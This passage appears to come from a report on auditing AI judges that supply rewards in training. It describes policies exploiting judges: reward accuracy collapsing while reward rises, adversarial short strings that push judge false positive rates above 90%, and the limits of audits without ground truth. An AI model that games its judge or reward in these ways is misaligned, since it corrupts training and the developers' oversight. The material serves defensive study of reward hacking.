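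Once training begins, the audit has to use the policy's current outputs. A test on the original outputs would have missed the judge's decline in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics runs. Gupta and Joshi describe another run, in which the reward came from a majority vote among the policy's own answers. The reward's accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. They recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, but accuracy fell so quickly in that run that the rates should probably be measured much more often.

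*VeriFine* (2026), which concerns models that reason about physical tasks, describes a procedure for doing this. The researchers track the policy's progress on a fixed set of tasks with a separate judge that relies on human annotations. If progress stalls, or if the training judge's reward rises without a matching improvement, they collect uncertain, inconsistent and high-impact cases from the newly updated policy and use them to improve the training judge. They include both low- and high-scoring outputs because both help define the judge's decision boundary.

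Measuring false positives takes more checking as the policy improves. If 90% of outputs are correct, a developer has to check about 1,000 to find 100 wrong ones. Checking only accepted outputs takes less work and shows what share of the rewards go to wrong answers, but a developer can't calculate J from accepted outputs alone. Cai and colleagues recheck rejected answers, but rechecking accepted ones matters more for debate, because training can amplify the false positives among them.

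Random samples are unlikely to include the judge's worst cases, so the audit should also search for them. One way is to generate many outputs per question and check whether the one the judge scores highest is correct. Another is to train a disposable copy of the policy against the judge with a weak penalty and study what it learns. The search should use both the proposer and the critic, since a critic that can get the judge to reject correct answers also damages the reward.

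Gupta and Joshi report that an automated search in *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) found short strings that pushed false positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. These rates are an upper bound, and more realistic additions fooled the judges less often. After the researchers trained a judge to resist the strings, none of the eight collapses they had seen in training happened again. But a new search found strings that produced false positive rates of 8.75% to 31%. Even if a search finds no such strings, the judge may have weaknesses that the search missed.

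### What no audit can measure without ground truth

A developer can measure a judge's inconsistency and many of its superficial biases on any question without knowing the right answer. If the judge changes its verdict when the answers swap places, or when someone adds padding to an argument, at least one of the verdicts is wrong. But these tests won't detect a false belief that leads the judge to the same verdict every time.

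Without ground truth, the pass rate can't determine the judge's error rates or the policy's accuracy. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones on questions people can check, and accepts 70% of the policy's answers on questions nobody can check. If its error rates are the same on both sets, the policy is right on 73% of the questions nobody can check. If the judge instead accepts 60% of incorrect answers on those questions, and still 85% of correct ones, the policy is right on only 40%.

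Developers can try to estimate the missing error rates from easier questions, slow expert reviews, or questions whose answers will become known later. All three methods rely on the judge making similar errors on questions that can't be checked. This may not hold, because the features that make an answer easy to check may also make it easier to judge. Agreement between several judges doesn't show that they are accurate, since they may make the same mistakes.

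The search for worst cases has the same problem. It can find an answer that the judge strongly prefers to all the others, but only someone who knows the truth can tell whether that answer is an exploit or the best one.
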